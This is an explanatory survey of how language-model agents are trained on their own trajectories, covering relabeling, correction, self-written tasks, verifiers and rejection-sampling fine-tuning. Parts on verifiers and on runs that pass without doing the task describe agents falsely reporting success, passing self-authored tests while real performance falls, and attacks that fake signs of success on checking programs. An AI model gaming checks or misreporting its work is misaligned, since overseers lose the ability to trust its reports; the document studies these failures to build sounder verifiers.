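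In one experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a newer version of GPT-3.5 instead of Mistral, so the student was much more similar to the model that wrote the reasons. The student's WebShop score fell slightly in round 1, from 48.0% to 46.8%. This wasn't a fair test of the full method, because OpenAI's service allowed training only on successful trajectories. Mistral could presumably write the reasons too, but they might be worse.

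### Exploring first and naming the task afterwards

A3T keeps the task fixed and changes how the agent attempts it. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) instead lets an agent explore without a task, then has a model write an instruction describing what the agent did. For example, if the agent opens an email from Darcy and forwards it to Dionis, the instruction is to find Darcy's email and forward it to Dionis.

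Aimless runs often don't fit any sensible instruction, so BAGEL revises the instruction and the run in turn. The agent starts over with the new instruction, and the model then labels the second run. This repeats for up to five rounds, until the model, given another prompt, judges that the run and the instruction match. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 for every step. They put the resulting demonstrations into the agent's prompt and left fine-tuning for later work.

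BAGEL raised the agent's average score from 46.8 to 61.0 on ten tasks chosen because they were hard for the agent. The tasks came from MiniWoB++, a collection of small artificial web pages. The score was 53.0 without the back-and-forth, and 56.0 with it when BAGEL started from instructions that the model made up before exploring.

In *NNetNav*, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to longer runs on full websites and fine-tune on the results. They give three reasons for exploring first. A made-up instruction can be plausible but impossible, such as deleting a post that the user has no way to delete. A model that has seen only a site's home page can't ask about one programmer's contributions to a project, because it doesn't know that the programmer or the project exists. And the developer can control how complex made-up instructions are only by rewording the prompt and hoping that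 the model writes harder ones.

Most long explorations of a website accomplish nothing useful, so NNetNav ends unpromising ones early. After every four actions, a model summarizes how the pages have changed and proposes an instruction that would explain the run so far. The same model, with another prompt, judges whether the instruction fits. If it fits, the pipeline saves the run with its instruction and keeps exploring, so one long run can supply several examples. Otherwise, the pipeline ends the run. The reasoning is that a complex task consists of smaller tasks that can be described, so a run whose first actions don't fit an instruction is unlikely to become useful. On MiniWoB++, this check ended 65% of the runs after their first four actions.

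The saved actions may still include detours, because the agent had no goal when it took them. NNetNav therefore returns to each recorded page and prompts the agent to choose an action given the new instruction. These new actions replace the original ones in the training data.

Fine-tuning on such data raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites. The paper's abstract describes the demonstrations as self-generated, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B produced them. Murty, Zhu and colleagues also ran a self-training experiment in which the 8B model did everything. It produced 302 demonstrations from 1,000 exploration runs, and fine-tuning on them raised its success rate from 1.0% to 5.3%.

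| Website type | Before self-training (%) | After self-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 3.8 | 15.4 |
| Maps | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Content management | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reddit-style forum | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These scores may rest on very few successes. For example, solving one task out of 26 would give 3.8%, and solving four would give 15.4%. Still, the model's score on the map site rose from zero without help from a stronger model.

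A separate comparison tested whether to write instructions before or after exploring. GPT-4o-mini produced the training data in each case for the same 8B student, whose average reward on MiniWoB++ was 0.28 before training. Training on data that began with made-up instructions left the reward at 0.28, while training on NNetNav's data, which began with exploration, raised it to 0.48. When GPT-4o-mini instead attempted NNetNav's instructions from scratch, the student reached only 0.36. The instructions were the same, so the gain from 0.36 to 0.48 came from keeping the explored trajectories.

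### Giving failed runs a goal they did achieve

A developer may not need new exploration, because a failed rollout can still demonstrate a different task. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, compares seven suppliers and picks one that costs slightly too much. The run fails, but it is a good demonstration of comparing seven suppliers. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) turns such failures into training data by rewriting the request to match what the agent did and leaving the trajectory unchanged. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method that treats whatever state a program reached as if it had been the goal.

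AgentHER first discards runs with serious errors, such as made-up observations. It then lists what each remaining run achieved, writes a natural request that the run satisfies, and has a second model check the match. On WebArena, GPT-3.5 produced 3,000 failed runs, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the requests, and Qwen2.5-72B checked them and accepted 2,144 runs. The relabeling cost $2.98 in total.

Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result and tested it on 200 other WebArena tasks. People also read a sample of the new requests to see how many didn't fit their runs.

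| Training data | Requests that didn't fit (%) | Test tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes plus relabeled failures, two models checking | 2.9 | 26.5 |
| The same, one model checking | 5.9 | 25.7 |
| The same, no minimum confidence for accepting a request | 15.0 | 22.3 |
| Failures given random requests | not measured | 20.4 |
| Successes only | none relabeled | 17.8 |

Bad labels matter because training raises the probability of the recorded actions given the request. If a run that put a jacket in the shopping cart and stopped is labeled "buy the jacket", the student learns to stop at the cart when a user wants to buy something. A vague label teaches the student to guess a detail that it should have looked for or asked about. In BAGEL, Murty, Manning and colleagues removed by hand the demonstrations that didn't carry out their instructions, and the MiniWoB++ score rose by another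 7 points.

Agents can apparently learn what valid actions look like even from runs with the wrong labels, though. Training on failed runs paired with random requests beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points. Shuffling the instructions among BAGEL's demonstrations reduced their benefit by only 0.8 points on ToolQA, a set of questions that require several tools. These differences are small, and with 200 test tasks, even AgentHER's main gain of 8.7 points is only about two standard errors.

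Even correctly labeled trajectories may not represent the tasks in the test. All of BAGEL's demonstrations for a flight-booking page were for flights in December, while the test covered the whole year. Relabeling can't control which tasks appear, because they depend on what the agent tends to do. Ding's evidence is more encouraging, since the relabeled requests covered 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for the original successes.

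AgentHER depended on other models at every stage of its first round. In two further rounds, the trained Qwen model generated the failed trajectories itself, but relabeling them still relied on GPT-4o-mini. Qwen's score rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

### Correcting a run before it fails

Relabeling discards the original task. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called STeP that aims to complete it instead. A stronger model monitors the agent and intervenes when the agent makes a mistake.

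In one WebShop example, the agent has to buy a beige bath brush with a long handle for less than $40. It finds a suitable brush but selects green. The stronger model then writes a first-person reflection pointing out that the color doesn't match the request, and selects beige. The agent carries on and buys the right brush. Unlike a flawless trajectory, the finished one contains an error, a reflection and a recovery.

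Training on the whole trajectory would also teach the student to select green. STeP prevents this by extending the mask that already covers observations. If $t_i$ and $a_i$ are the thought and action at step $i$, and $h_i$ is the history before it, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \delta_i \log p_\theta(t_i, a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\delta_i$ is 0 for a wrong step and 1 for any other. The wrong step stays in the history, so the student reads it and learns how to recover from it without learning to make it.

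The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on half of a set of expert trajectories, with thoughts written by GPT-4. This agent attempted the remaining tasks while Qwen1.5-110B checked each step. The researchers kept the 708 corrected runs that earned the full reward, then fine-tuned the original Llama model on these runs and the first half of the expert data. The table gives the average reward over test sets from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, which simulates school science experiments.

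| Training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Half the expert trajectories | 0.624 |
| All the expert trajectories | 0.636 |
| Half the expert trajectories and 708 corrected runs | 0.672 |
| The same, without masking the wrong steps | 0.665 |

Adding the corrected runs improved the agent more than adding the other half of the expert data, which was several times larger. Masking helped little on average, and its effect varied a lot between tasks. On one ALFWorld test set, the agent scored 0.816 when trained without the mask and 0.716 with it. The researchers suggest that wrong actions do little harm in ALFWorld, so an agent that tries them may explore more.

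The reflections in STeP's "self-reflected" trajectories come from Qwen1.5-110B rather than the student model. Chen, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a small agent still struggles to act as its own teacher because it can't produce enough good trajectories. AutoAct had a similar problem, since its untrained model detected little beyond formatting errors and repetition.

One result suggests that the corrector may not need to be an expert. Qwen1.5-110B scored only about 0.2 on SciWorld when it acted alone with one worked example, yet training on data that included its corrections raised the student's reward on unfamiliar SciWorld tasks from 0.541 to 0.660. Spotting another agent's mistake may be easier than doing the whole task, although the student's basic skill at SciWorld came from the expert trajectories.

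### Setting tasks the agent can sometimes solve

A developer can also change the pool of tasks. A model can easily write its own tasks, but they may be trivial or impossible. AutoAct's self-written questions had no independent check on their answers. Zhou and colleagues add one by having the model write part of each task as code. Llama-3.1-8B first tries out the tools, then writes an instruction, a program that checks for success, an example solution, and three attempts that should fail.

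The pipeline runs the code and discards any task that doesn't behave as intended. In the online-store environment, 47.7% of the drafts had a checking program that ran. In 9.5%, the checker also accepted the example solution. Only 5.2% passed the full test, which also required the checker to reject all three bad attempts. At that rate, producing 800 usable tasks requires about 15,000 drafts.

The bad attempts were necessary. When the pipeline required only a working example solution, it favored checkers that were too lenient, some of which passed an agent that had done nothing. After the bad attempts were added, one of the researchers read a sample of 50 rollouts and found no false successes of this kind. Good attempts still failed on many tasks because the instruction left something out. For example, one instruction was to return one of the user's latest orders, without specifying which.

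The same 8B model then attempted these tasks, and the researchers trained it on its successful attempts. Its average success rate on four existing sets of test tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where the rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, while in the online store it rose only from 8.9% to 13.0%. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged its own success, averaged 12.9%. This is self-synthesis in the strict sense because the 8B model wrote every task and trajectory used in training and also played the customers.

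Adding tasks helped more than adding attempts at the same tasks. With 200 tasks, extra rollouts improved the model on those tasks but slightly lowered its score on the test tasks. With 800, extra rollouts steadily improved the test score too. A drawback of the strict filter is that it left the 8B model's tasks less varied in difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured by the length of the example solution. The 70B model's tasks kept their variety.

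*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gets the solution from exploration instead. A model explores broadly, then follows up promising discoveries. It writes a task based on what it found, and its recorded actions become the reference solution, which another agent replays to confirm that the task is possible. Because the solution is already known, the task can be harder than any the agent could solve from the instruction alone. AgentEvolver controls difficulty by counting the objects, properties and operations in the solution.

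Such counts don't reflect the particular agent in training, though. The computer-use agent in *SEAgent* (2025) gets new tasks based on how its earlier ones went. In a presentation program, for example, it first has to add a rectangle. Once it has done that and seen the options panel that appears, it has to draw a green rectangle with 50% transparency.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, measure difficulty directly as the agent's current success rate. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B writes tasks and another attempts them. If the agent solves $k$ of the $n$ variations of a task, its estimated success rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$, and the model that wrote the task receives the reward

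$$R = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat{p}-0.5)^2\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls away from its maximum at 50%.

The choice of 50% follows from how reinforcement learning uses a reward. Let $r$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If training subtracts the average reward $p$, the size of the update from one attempt is proportional to $r-p$, and the expected square of that quantity is

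$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If the agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, then $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.25. At $p=0.05$ it is 0.0475, less than a fifth as much, and at 0 or 1 it is zero and the agent learns nothing. The calculation assumes that the rest of the update is about the same size for successes and failures. It fits rejection sampling fine-tuning less well, because a task with a 90% success rate supplies more trajectories than one with 50%, but they mostly teach the model what it already does.

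The agent initially solved 13.8% of the generated tasks, and this share soon settled between 40% and 60%. The tasks also seemed to get harder, since the agent's answers were 49% longer by the sixth round. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6, though some of that gain came from an existing dataset that Guo and colleagues also used for training. To measure the effect of choosing the difficulty, they compared GenEnv with a version whose task writer wasn't trained, and GenEnv did 12.3% better. GenEnv's ALFWorld score of 54.5% isn't comparable with A3T's, because Guo and colleagues scored each step of a task separately.

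GenEnv's task writer also supplies the reference answers. If an answer is wrong, a capable agent will seem to fail every time, so the writer earns little reward for the task and learns to avoid similar ones. This discourages unsolvable tasks in general but, unlike replaying a recorded solution, doesn't guarantee that any particular task can be solved.

### When the success rate is zero

A language model's probability $p$ of producing a successful trajectory is rarely exactly zero, but if it is one in a million, 16 rollouts will almost certainly all fail. More sampling helps only when $p$ is small but not negligible. GenEnv has the same limitation. If the agent fails every task in every batch, every task gets the same reward, so the task-writing model gets no information about which tasks were closer to the right difficulty. GenEnv needs some tasks that the agent already solves about half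 the time.

Random actions can solve a task the agent always fails if the agent is missing one action and the environment offers a short list of actions to choose from. They help much less when the agent has to write a correct database query or a long piece of code, since a random string will almost never work. Correction doesn't depend on a short list of actions, but it requires a person or model that can supply the right step. STeP used a model with more than ten times as many parameters as the student.

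Exploration and relabeling don't require the model to succeed on the original task. They produce valid examples of other tasks, which help with the original one only if the tasks share enough skills. The same is true of self-written tasks with tested solutions. Of the experiments described here, only NNetNav's self-training run raised the success rate on a group of test tasks above zero without another model's help, and it did so on only one of the four websites where the 8B model had started at zero.

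## Deciding which self-made trajectories to train on

Every way of getting more successes out of a weak model also produces more failures, and a verifier has to separate the two. How clean the result is depends on the model as well as the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts a share $s$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the share of the kept data that is correct is

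$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

A verifier with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.2$ accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. From 1,000 rollouts at a 20% success rate, it keeps 180 successes and 160 failures, so 53% of the kept data is correct. At a 5% success rate, it keeps 45 successes and 190 failures, so only 19% is correct.

| Success rate ($p$) | Correct share of kept data, accepting 20% of failures | Failures the verifier may accept if 90% of kept data is to be correct |
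|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 10% |
| 20% | 53% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 19% | 0.5% |

A weak model needs a verifier that hardly ever accepts a failure, because accepting bad runs puts errors into the training data, while rejecting good ones mostly just requires extra rollouts. However, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found on math problems that a given verifier helped weaker models more, because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

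### Answers, tests and environment checks

The simplest verifier compares the agent's final answer with a known one. It needs reference answers, but a closed model doesn't have to write them. It accepts lucky guesses, which are common when there are few possible answers. An agent that guesses on yes/no questions, for example, passes half the time. The verifier also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, as it did on HotpotQA.

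Unit tests take a lot of work to set up but can accept many different solutions to the same programming task. Many repositories include them, so no closed model is needed, but any flaw in the tests carries over into the data. Yin, Chen and colleagues (*VerifierBench*, 2026) audited the official checks of 267 tasks from agent benchmarks and had to drop 45 of them. In 35 of the 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

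A developer without tests can compare code changes, as SERA does, or have a model write the checks. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the same information that an agent attempting the task would get, and asked each to write a program that judges solutions. These programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. The closed GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. The open-weight Kimi K3 accepted slightly more valid solutions (70%) but rejected only 83% of invalid ones.

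Checking programs that rejected every solution submitted for their task accounted for at least 88% of the wrongly rejected solutions in the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed. In one task involving a credit-card application, the program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Such a program removes the whole task from the training data, though it doesn't add errors.

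An environment check examines what a run leaves behind, such as an order in a store's database. A programmer usually writes a rule for each task, and running the rule takes little compute and no model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checks of the final state matched human judgments on 113 of 120 computer tasks, compared with 95 for a judging model.

Rules written in advance can still be too strict. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), experts reviewed web-agent runs. They judged 83.8% of the runs that passed the benchmarks' official rules to be real successes, but only 55.9% of all the successful runs had passed those rules. A rule also misses any error it doesn't check for, so one that checks only for the right product in the order will pass an agent that also bought an unwanted warranty.

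### Judging models

Another model can read the trajectory and decide whether it succeeded. This takes at least one model call per trajectory but requires no answer key or access to the environment's internal state. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges on 1,302 trajectories that experts had labeled. No judge's precision exceeded 70%, which means at least 30% of the trajectories each one accepted were failures. GPT-4o reached 69.8% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 reached 67.7%, so paying for a closed judge improved precision only slightly.

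The judges often accepted the agent's own account of events. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier, which was designed to rely more on screenshots. It writes success criteria from the task before it reads the run. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and checks separately for unwanted side effects.

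On 140 runs labeled by Microsoft's annotators, the Universal Verifier accepted 1% of failures. WebVoyager's judge, an older design based on GPT-4o, accepted 45%, and WebJudge accepted 22%. On 106 runs labeled by outside annotators, the figures were 8%, 60% and 40%. The second set is the fairer test because the researchers had refined the Universal Verifier on the first. The Universal Verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successes in both sets.

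It runs on GPT-5.2, so it again relies on a closed model and is subject to OpenAI's restrictions on selecting training data. Rosset and colleagues mainly credit their design for the improvement, but the stronger model also helped. When they ran the WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2, it accepted 28% of the failures in the second set, down from 60%.

A model can also judge its own runs without involving another model, but whatever misled the agent may also mislead the judge. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this with ten command-line agents. They replayed each run up to the first complete solution, scored that solution with the official tests, and compared the score with the result of the agent's own checks. The agents accepted 90% of their correct solutions but rejected only 61% of the wrong ones. Just 52% of the solutions they accepted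 were correct.

The next table puts these measurements into the formula. For the two judges from the Microsoft study, it uses the outside annotators' labels.

| Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Correct share of kept data at $p=20\%$ | Correct share at $p=5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks written by GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 5% | 76% | 40% |
| Checks written by Kimi K3 | 70% | 17% | 51% | 18% |
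| WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | 88% | 60% | 27% | 7% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 69% | 8% | 68% | 31% |
| Agents' checks of their own work | 90% | 39% | 37% | 11% |

The verifiers were measured on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. But if only 5% of trajectories succeeded, filtering with any of these verifiers would leave a dataset of mostly failures.

### What the filter does to the trained model

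AutoAct gained nothing measurable from training on its unfiltered trajectories, and in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), skipping the filter did serious damage. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 had to reproduce series of related pull requests from nine software projects. GLM-4.6 also compared each result with the human developers' change and scored it from 0 to 1. When a score was too low, the agent got written feedback and could revise its work, for up to three rounds. The filter kept runs that scored at least 0.8.

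The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own trajectories, once with the filter and once without.

| Benchmark | Untuned GLM-4.6 | Tuned, unfiltered | Tuned, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench, retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
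| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The filter prevented a collapse, but the model trained on the filtered trajectories scored only 0.016 higher on average than the untuned one. All of that gain came from SciCode, where the scores are consistent with a rise from 4 to 11 solved problems out of 65. The average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48.

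The size of the collapse is puzzling. A model already minimizes the expected loss on text sampled from itself, so training on a fair sample of its own runs should change it very little. The training tasks were much longer than those in SWE-bench and used different harnesses, so the model may have carried habits from failed long runs over to tasks it could previously do. The filter may not explain the whole difference between the tuned models, because feedback based on the human solution had improved some of the kept runs.

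That judge had a human solution to compare with. Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, used no answer key at all. Qwen-1.5-72B attempted all 812 WebArena tasks, and a simple filter removed three kinds of run:

- runs in which the model wrote that the task was impossible or that it couldn't continue
- runs that ended in a refusal or an empty answer
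- runs in which the website returned an error or the model wrote an unreadable action

The filter kept 58 runs, of which 25 were real successes. This raised the share of real successes from 7.1% to 43.1%. In terms of the formula, the filter accepted 43% of the successes and 4% of the failures.

Patel and colleagues trained the model on steps from these runs and on tasks, web pages and actions that the model had made up. It then completed 76 of 812 tasks (9.4%), up from 58 (7.1%). The gain is about 1.6 standard errors, and the training runs came from the same tasks as the test. Training on the made-up examples alone lowered the score to 6.2%.

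A second round of training using only the real runs reached 8.4%, down from 8.9% after the first round on this data. The filter now kept 131 runs, but only 33 were successes, so the failures in the data had tripled from 33 to 98. The filter relied on the model reporting its own failures, and the first round had trained the model only on runs without such reports, which may be why more failures got through.

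Newer work has improved on both the score and the filter. In Lù and colleagues' study, experts found that Qwen2.5-VL, a later open-weight model, completed 33.3% of a sample of WebArena tasks without any self-training. To filter trajectories, pipelines such as *ANCHOR* (2026) now use a model to compare the final screen with the task. People agreed with that model's judgments on 87 of 100 audited runs.

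### Keeping the good steps of failed runs

Discarding failed runs entirely wastes many good steps. For *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) read 20 coding trajectories by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. In their method, a critic model labels each step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then masks the harmful steps but leaves them in the history, as STeP does. Successful runs go into the training data unchanged.

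They tested the method on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from SWE-smith, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the student.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failed runs only | 28.5 |
| Failed runs only, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
| All runs, no masking | 28.5 |
| Successful runs only | 30.9 |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2 |
| All runs, harmful steps masked everywhere | 29.4 |

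The method beat ordinary rejection sampling by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The gain is modest, since repeating the same training with a different random seed shifted the score by 1.1 points on average. The step-filtered dataset was also twice as large, and Slinko and colleagues didn't test whether adding the rest of SWE-smith's nearly 10,000 successful runs would have helped just as much.

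The critic was Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model, and using it on 5,000 runs cost $660. On 444 steps that people had labeled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors could explain why masking steps in the successful runs lowered the score.

SWE-smith's trajectories also came from a much stronger teacher. Training on only the teacher's failed runs raised the student's score from 7.0% to 28.5%, so even those runs contained a lot that the student couldn't yet do. A model's own failures contain much less that is new to it, and nobody has shown that step filtering works as well on them.

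### When a model can improve without outside labels

Researchers often say that a model can improve on its own if it is better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues make this precise. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model produces trajectory $y$ for task $x$, and let $J(\pi)$ be its average score. A verifier gives each trajectory a score $v(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns that score into a weight. Filtering changes the distribution to

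$$\pi_v(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,w(v(x,y)),$$

and the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}=J(\pi_v)-J(\pi).$$

In rejection sampling, $w$ is 1 for an accepted trajectory and 0 for a rejected one. If trajectories simply succeed or fail, $J(\pi)$ is the success rate $p$, and $J(\pi_v)$ is the correct share of the kept data. For a single task, the gap then works out to

$$\frac{p(1-p)(s-f)}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

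The gap between the filtered data's success rate and the model's own is positive whenever the verifier accepts successes more often than failures, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The model therefore doesn't have to be a good judge. If it perfectly imitated the 19%-correct dataset from the first example, its success rate would still rise from 5% to 19%. Real training imitates the filtered data imperfectly, so the guaranteed improvement is the gap minus whatever is lost in training.

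The formula applies to one task at a time. A filter that just keeps more runs from easy tasks raises the share of correct runs in the whole dataset, but it doesn't make the model better at any task. Some of the rise from 7% to 43% in Patel and colleagues' data may come from this effect.

Outside agent tasks, the gap often doesn't exist. Song, Zhang and colleagues found none on math problems for small models such as Llama-2-7B, with nearly every method of self-checking. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, presumably because checking a fact requires knowing it. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from filtering their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points.

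For agents, Luo and colleagues' measurements point to a real gap, since the agents passed 90% of their correct solutions and at most 39% of their wrong ones. When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes advanced models that produce good trajectories and still struggle to judge them without a known answer. LongCat's developers trained the model to assess its own rollouts whenever progress stalled, and it then learned faster. Agents can apparently judge their own work well enough to learn something from it, but not well enough to produce clean data when successes are rare.

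A model can also use agreement among its own attempts as the verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a generation-verification gap as existing when the answer chosen from several attempts, for example by majority vote, is right more often than a single attempt. Agreement suits questions with short answers, but it is harder to apply to a coding agent because correct solutions rarely match line by line.

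### Runs that pass without doing the task

A filter keeps whatever passes it, including failures that look like successes. In the example with a 5% success rate, the verifier wrongly accepted 19% of all rollouts, and these failures make up 81% of the kept data. If the verifier always accepts those kinds of failure, a model that imitates the data perfectly will pass every check in the next round while succeeding only 19% of the time, without any intent to cheat. The filter then has nothing left to reject, so the model stops improving.

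*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses the term "verifier–deployment gap" for cases in which an agent keeps scoring well on tests it wrote itself while its real performance is low or falling. Measuring the gap requires a separate evaluation that the agent never sees. A developer who watches only the pass rate on the agent's own tests could mistake a decline for progress.

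Under WebArena's official scoring, an agent that stops immediately and answers "N/A" to every task passes 38 of the 812. Qwen-1.5-72B passed only 58 before training, so a filter based on the official score could have filled its training data with runs that stopped immediately. Patel and colleagues' filter removed such runs.

Yin and colleagues tested checking programs written by language models against 798 attacks, which exploited missing checks, faked signs of success or interfered with the checking. GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted 7.4% of the attacks and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 13.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accepted only 0.8%, but a program that rejects nearly everything will also accept few attacks. On tasks that depended on the state of the environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

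Writing the success criteria before reading the trajectory helps. Rosset and colleagues found that a model doing both at once tailors the criteria to what the agent did. Combining verifiers also helps. If two independent verifiers each accept 90% of successes and 20% of failures, requiring both to accept would keep 81% of successes and 4% of failures. When 5% of trajectories succeed, this would raise the share of successes among accepted trajectories from 19% to 52%.

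Checks by the same model are far from independent. When Song, Zhang and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 check its math answers in three ways, each method alone raised the share of correct answers by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and requiring an answer to pass all three raised it by 3.7. A program that inspects the final state and a model that reads the trajectory probably miss fewer of the same errors.

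## Training on the model's own successes and repeating the cycle

After filtering, the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept trajectories with the masked loss. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, and a short derivation shows what one round can achieve.

### Why imitating successes is reinforcement learning

Let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces trajectory $\tau$ on a given task. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model's success rate on the task is

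$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Reinforcement learning raises $J$ by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

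To estimate the policy gradient, the developer samples rollouts and averages their contributions. Failures contribute nothing because their reward is 0. Each success contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which fine-tuning on that trajectory moves the parameters. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this argument for reasoning problems.

For agents, the derivation also explains why the loss masks observations. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's tokens and of the observations. The environment produces the observations, so their probabilities don't depend on $\theta$ and add nothing to the gradient.

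The match is exact only for the first small update, because after that the model has changed and the data hasn't. If training continues on the same data, the model approaches a fixed target, which is its old distribution restricted to successes:

$$q(\tau)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{p}.$$

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the fine-tuning loss in these terms, as the cross-entropy between the reward-weighted sampling distribution and the model.

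Suppose an agent in an online store succeeds in 5% of its attempts, 4% by searching for a product's name and 1% by browsing categories. The target then multiplies the probability of every success by 20, so a perfectly trained agent would search by name 80% of the time and browse 20%. A third method that would work but that the agent never tries would still have a probability of zero.

One round of training on its own successes makes the agent more likely to repeat them. With perfect training and a perfect verifier, one round would raise the success rate to 100% on tasks the agent already sometimes completes, and a second round on the same tasks would add nothing. Gains on other tasks depend on generalization. If training on one purchase teaches the agent to check a product's color before buying, it may succeed at purchases it used to get wrong, and the next round can train on those successes.

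### The cycle, from STaR to web agents

The repeated procedure has four steps:

1. The current model attempts every training task several times.
2. The verifier discards the failures.
3. The developer fine-tunes on the remaining trajectories, sometimes together with those from earlier rounds. Training can start from the latest model or from the original one.
4. The new model repeats the cycle until its score on separate tasks stops rising.

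Zelikman and colleagues used this cycle to teach GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to reason before answering. They gave it ten worked examples and 9,741 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and retrained the original model each round to avoid overfitting. The final model answered 72.5% of test questions correctly, compared with about 60% for GPT-J and 73.0% for a model 30 times larger when both were trained to answer directly.

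The model stopped improving once it solved no new training questions, so Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint for each question it had failed and asked for reasoning that led there. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. A3T later did something similar by writing reasons for random actions.

In *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023) applied the cycle to a search agent built on Google's PaLM 2. The agent searches and summarizes the results for as long as it decides it needs more information, and then drafts an answer. Finally, it checks whether the draft addresses the question and whether the search results support it. The training questions had no reference answers, so a language model ranked the agent's candidate steps, and fine-tuning used the best ones.

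On Bamboogle, the set of 125 questions that Chen and colleagues also used for FireAct, the largest PaLM 2 model scored 70.3% with prompting alone, 74.0% after one round and 76.1% after two. The total gain is about one standard error for a test of this size. The smallest model gained far more, rising from 44.7% in a pilot to 54.4% with the first round's data and 65.9% with the second's. But it learned from the largest model's trajectories, so only the largest model's gains come from training on its own.

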